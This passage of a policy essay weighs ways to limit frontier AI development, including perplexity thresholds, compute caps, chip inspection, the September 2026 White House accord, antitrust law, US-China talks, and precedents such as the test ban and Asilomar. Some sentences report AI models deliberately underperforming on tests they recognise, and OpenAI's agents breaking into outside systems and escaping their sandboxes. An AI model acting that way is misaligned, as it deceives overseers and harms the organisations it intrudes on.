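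Zach Stein-Perlman, who comments on AI companies' safety practices, raised this kind of objection in reply to Davidmanheim's post. Davidmanheim agreed that deliberate sabotage would be easy but thought most other measures would be even easier to game. An inspector with access to the training code could probably catch crude tricks, so the problem is much worse if companies test themselves.

The more serious weakness is that log-perplexity doesn't reflect the gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. If developers had agreed in 2023 not to go much below GPT-4's log-perplexity, they could have kept the agreement and still made nearly all the progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2.

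That is presumably why Pachocki wants "other measurements" too. Developers could agree to stop when a model passed *any* of several limits, such as limits on log-perplexity, hacking skill and the ability to do AI research. This would be safer than relying on one score, but each extra test gives companies something else to argue about. A model that recognises a test might also deliberately do badly on it, though this is harder when the test measures raw prediction error just after pretraining.

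Nobody has a good condition for lifting the limit, either. Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone will soon find a way to get strong evidence that resuming is safe. A successor to today's monitors would itself need testing, and researchers can't easily check whether it catches deception they have never seen.

### Limiting compute instead

Stein-Perlman would rather cap companies' compute. If a company holds off only on the final training run, he argues, its researchers keep finding better methods, and the company (or a thief) can use them all at once when the limit ends. A cap that covered all research computing would slow those discoveries too. Tenobrus, the METR employee, leans against a compute cap because so much recent progress comes from using compute more efficiently. If the compute needed for a given result halved every year, a cap that stayed the same for three years would end up allowing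 a model that would take eight times the cap to train with today's methods. A cap would therefore have to fall over time, or companies would have to combine it with a limit on capability.

Compute is easier to check than intentions, because frontier training needs large numbers of chips in buildings that satellites can see. But satellite images don't show what the chips are doing. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a copy of the model parameters they are working on. Companies would keep a record of every large training run, and inspectors would check whether the copies saved by a random sample of chips matched those records.

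Inspectors could look for a forbidden training run by checking a fairly small sample of a company's chips. If a company with 500,000 chips secretly used 100,000 for such a run, inspectors who checked 20 chips at random would have a 99% chance of picking at least one that was used (1 − 0.8²⁰). If the run used only 5,000 chips, they would have to check about 300 for a 95% chance. But inspectors can sample only the chips they know about, so they would miss smuggled chips and those in undeclared data centres. Rented chips are also a problem, because the data centre's owner may not know what its customer is training.

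Reinforcement learning is harder to inspect than pretraining. Pretraining keeps huge numbers of chips in constant contact, whereas in reinforcement learning the chips spend much of their time generating the model's attempts at tasks. From outside, that looks much like answering customers' questions. Inspectors would probably need to see the software as well as the hardware, and companies and governments would worry that inspectors might steal secrets.

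Embedded evaluators could do some of this work now with existing technology. They could hold the secret test set, run it on each new model, and look at the company's computing records. If they checked every three months, a company that broke a limit could train for at most three months before they noticed. The frontier usually gains about four ECI points in that time. But Anthropic and OpenAI's pledge contains no limit for the evaluators to enforce, and the evaluators have no power to stop a training run.

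### The White House accord

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump. The accord calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). Altman later presented the discussion of perplexity as a way to keep the companies' promise under the accord to set standards and best practices for safety.

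The accord doesn't limit how capable a model may be. An auditor can check whether a company followed its own procedures, but a company with weak procedures could pass. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (September 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and that Trump called it "morally binding". American regulators might still act against a company that publicly promises an audit and then skips it, because they can treat a broken public promise as deceptive. No Chinese company signed, and neither did Microsoft, the only company to have followed OpenAI in publishing its log-perplexity.

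### Could companies legally agree to slow down?

American competition law makes a private agreement between rivals risky. The Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially harsh on agreements between competitors to restrict output. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to delay their next models, customers could argue that the companies had conspired to sell older products at higher prices. Customers who won could collect three times their losses.

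Antitrust law may not excuse an agreement between AI companies to slow down, even if its purpose is safety. In the 1970s, the National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from bidding against one another on price, and argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 because it amounted to a claim that competition itself was harmful. An agreement to slow AI because racing is dangerous seems to rest on a similar claim. In 1969, the Justice Department also sued the largest American carmakers for allegedly agreeing to delay pollution controls, and they settled without admitting it. That agreement would have harmed the public, whereas a limit on AI is meant to protect it, but the suit shows that the government may challenge an agreement not to compete on technology even if it never mentions prices.

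In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies weren't immune from antitrust law just because government employees had known about their scheme and tacitly approved it. So the White House accord probably wouldn't protect a side deal on release dates.

Companies run less antitrust risk if they publish test results, adopt a common method of measurement, or make separate promises, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with evaluators. They can also ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a plan, though its answer wouldn't bind private plaintiffs. A law would be the surest solution, because a company that obeys a legal limit isn't conspiring with anyone. The legislation Amodei has outlined would have this advantage. Antitrust is therefore a good reason to prefer regulation to a private deal, but it's a weak excuse for a company not to delay its own model, since it could do that without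 consulting anyone.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that China and the US had held their first dialogue on AI as part of their trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Officials had met once before, in Geneva in May 2024. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the September meeting. The White House then announced a channel for communicating about incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", with the next meeting due by November. But Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it wasn't clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

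A channel between the US and Chinese governments could be useful even if they don't agree to limit development. OpenAI's agents have already broken into other organisations' systems without anyone telling them to. If they did the same to a Chinese power company, Beijing might think it was under attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who says it is unclear how either government would convince the other that such an attack wasn't deliberate.

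*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article from 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, suggested what the US and China should settle in their November talks. The two governments would agree on what counts as a serious risk, which incidents to report, how fast and in how much detail, and what would happen if one side failed to report. That would go well beyond a telephone line. Gilad Abiri, writing in the Chinese outlet Caixin, wanted the talks to move on to what developers must do before releasing a system.

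Bessent seemed to share some of this agenda. On 10 November he said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI shouldn't launch major military action by itself (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

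This sounds broader than the understanding Biden and Xi reached in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, but it didn't appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). Neither version limits how capable a model can be.

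Bessent and He don't appear to have held a separate meeting on AI at the summit. United Daily News reported that the two governments had set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, but it isn't clear whether that round took place. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

Trump's own position is unclear. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, he said after Shenzhen that both he and Xi wanted regulations. But he has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

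Even a modest channel between the American and Chinese governments can fail when they most need it. Since 1998, the two countries' armed forces have had an agreement to discuss safety at sea and in the air. According to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*, meetings stopped in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and resumed in April 2024. In February 2023, when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined to take his American counterpart's call.

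### Four earlier attempts at restraint

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, agreeing to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. An informal halt to testing had collapsed two years earlier, when the Soviet Union suddenly began a large series of tests. The treaty lasted, partly because a country could detect a forbidden explosion from outside its rival's borders, by picking up radioactive dust or using satellites. Fallout had also made atmospheric tests very unpopular.

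The treaty left out underground tests, which were easier to confuse with earthquakes. The United States had wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, but the Soviet Union had offered three. The treaty reduced fallout, but it didn't stop either country from developing new weapons, and together they carried out more than a thousand underground tests after it. France and China didn't sign. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

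A similar AI treaty would restrict whatever satellites can see, such as the size of new data centres. Companies would then probably put more effort into training at many smaller sites, which would be slower and more expensive but hard to ban.

The 1972 **Biological Weapons Convention** banned an entire class of weapons but had no inspectors. The Soviet Union hid much of its weapons programme inside Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to make medicines and vaccines. When anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learnt how large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

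A country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. Attempts to add inspections failed in 2001, when the United States rejected a draft because it thought inspections would expose commercial and defence secrets without catching cheats. Inspectors would face the same difficulty with AI, since a data centre training a forbidden model looks like one serving customers.

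**Asilomar.** In July 1974, a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because the group feared that a modified bacterium might spread disease. Researchers largely complied. In February 1975, about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the risk. For riskier experiments, researchers would use sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside them.

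The following year, the US National Institutes of Health turned this approach into rules for the research it funded, so a laboratory that broke them could lose its grants. The pause was short, it was clear how it would end, and few of the researchers had products to sell. Genentech, the first company to build a business on the technique, was founded only in 1976. The agency loosened the rules as time passed without the feared accidents.

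Pachocki's idea of a milestone resembles Asilomar's, but AI developers have no equivalent of the weakened bacterium. OpenAI's agents repeatedly got out of the sandboxes that were supposed to contain them.

**Reproductive human cloning.** After Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, dozens of countries banned cloning human babies. No binding worldwide treaty or US federal law specifically bans it, yet nobody has produced a credible case of a cloned child. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and a doctor who tried the same with people would risk miscarriages, deformities and the end of their career. Hardly anyone needs the procedure, because infertile couples have better options.

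Gene editing is a useful comparison because one scientist broke a norm that nearly all the others accepted. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had helped create two babies with edited genes, despite a broad consensus that it was too early. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years, but the babies had already been born.

### What makes AI different

An agreement is easier because only a few companies can afford frontier training. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips. By contrast, far more laboratories could do the DNA experiments that Berg's group wanted to postpone. But a limit would become harder to enforce as training methods improved. If the number of chips needed halved each year, a run that takes 100,000 today would need 12,500 in three years, and many more organisations could do it. A rival that stole a model wouldn't have to pay to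 train it.

AI development is only partly visible to inspectors. They can find the largest data centres, as they could detect a nuclear explosion, but it is harder to tell what the chips inside are doing, just as it was hard to tell that Soviet vaccine factories were hiding weapons work. Once a company has trained a model, it can copy the finished parameters onto a few drives, so inspectors have to catch a violation while the chips are still running.

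AI's commercial value is the biggest obstacle to a limit. Atmospheric nuclear tests had no commercial market, and human cloning has almost none. The Asilomar pause on some genetic engineering experiments lasted only months and came mostly before there was an industry that could lose money. Anthropic, by contrast, earned more than 80% of one quarter's revenue from models less than six months old. A year-long limit would cost the leading AI companies a lot of money, and the cost would grow as customers found more uses for stronger models.

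Those differences suggest that the leading American companies could keep to a limit if a law set it and embedded evaluators measured it. There are few of them, they already publish some of the necessary figures, and a regulator could fine them or block a release. An agreement with China would need inspections that neither government has offered. The Partial Test Ban Treaty is a precedent for starting with something each side can check by itself. For AI, that probably means counting large data centres and chips, even though a count would do less to control what developers can build with them.
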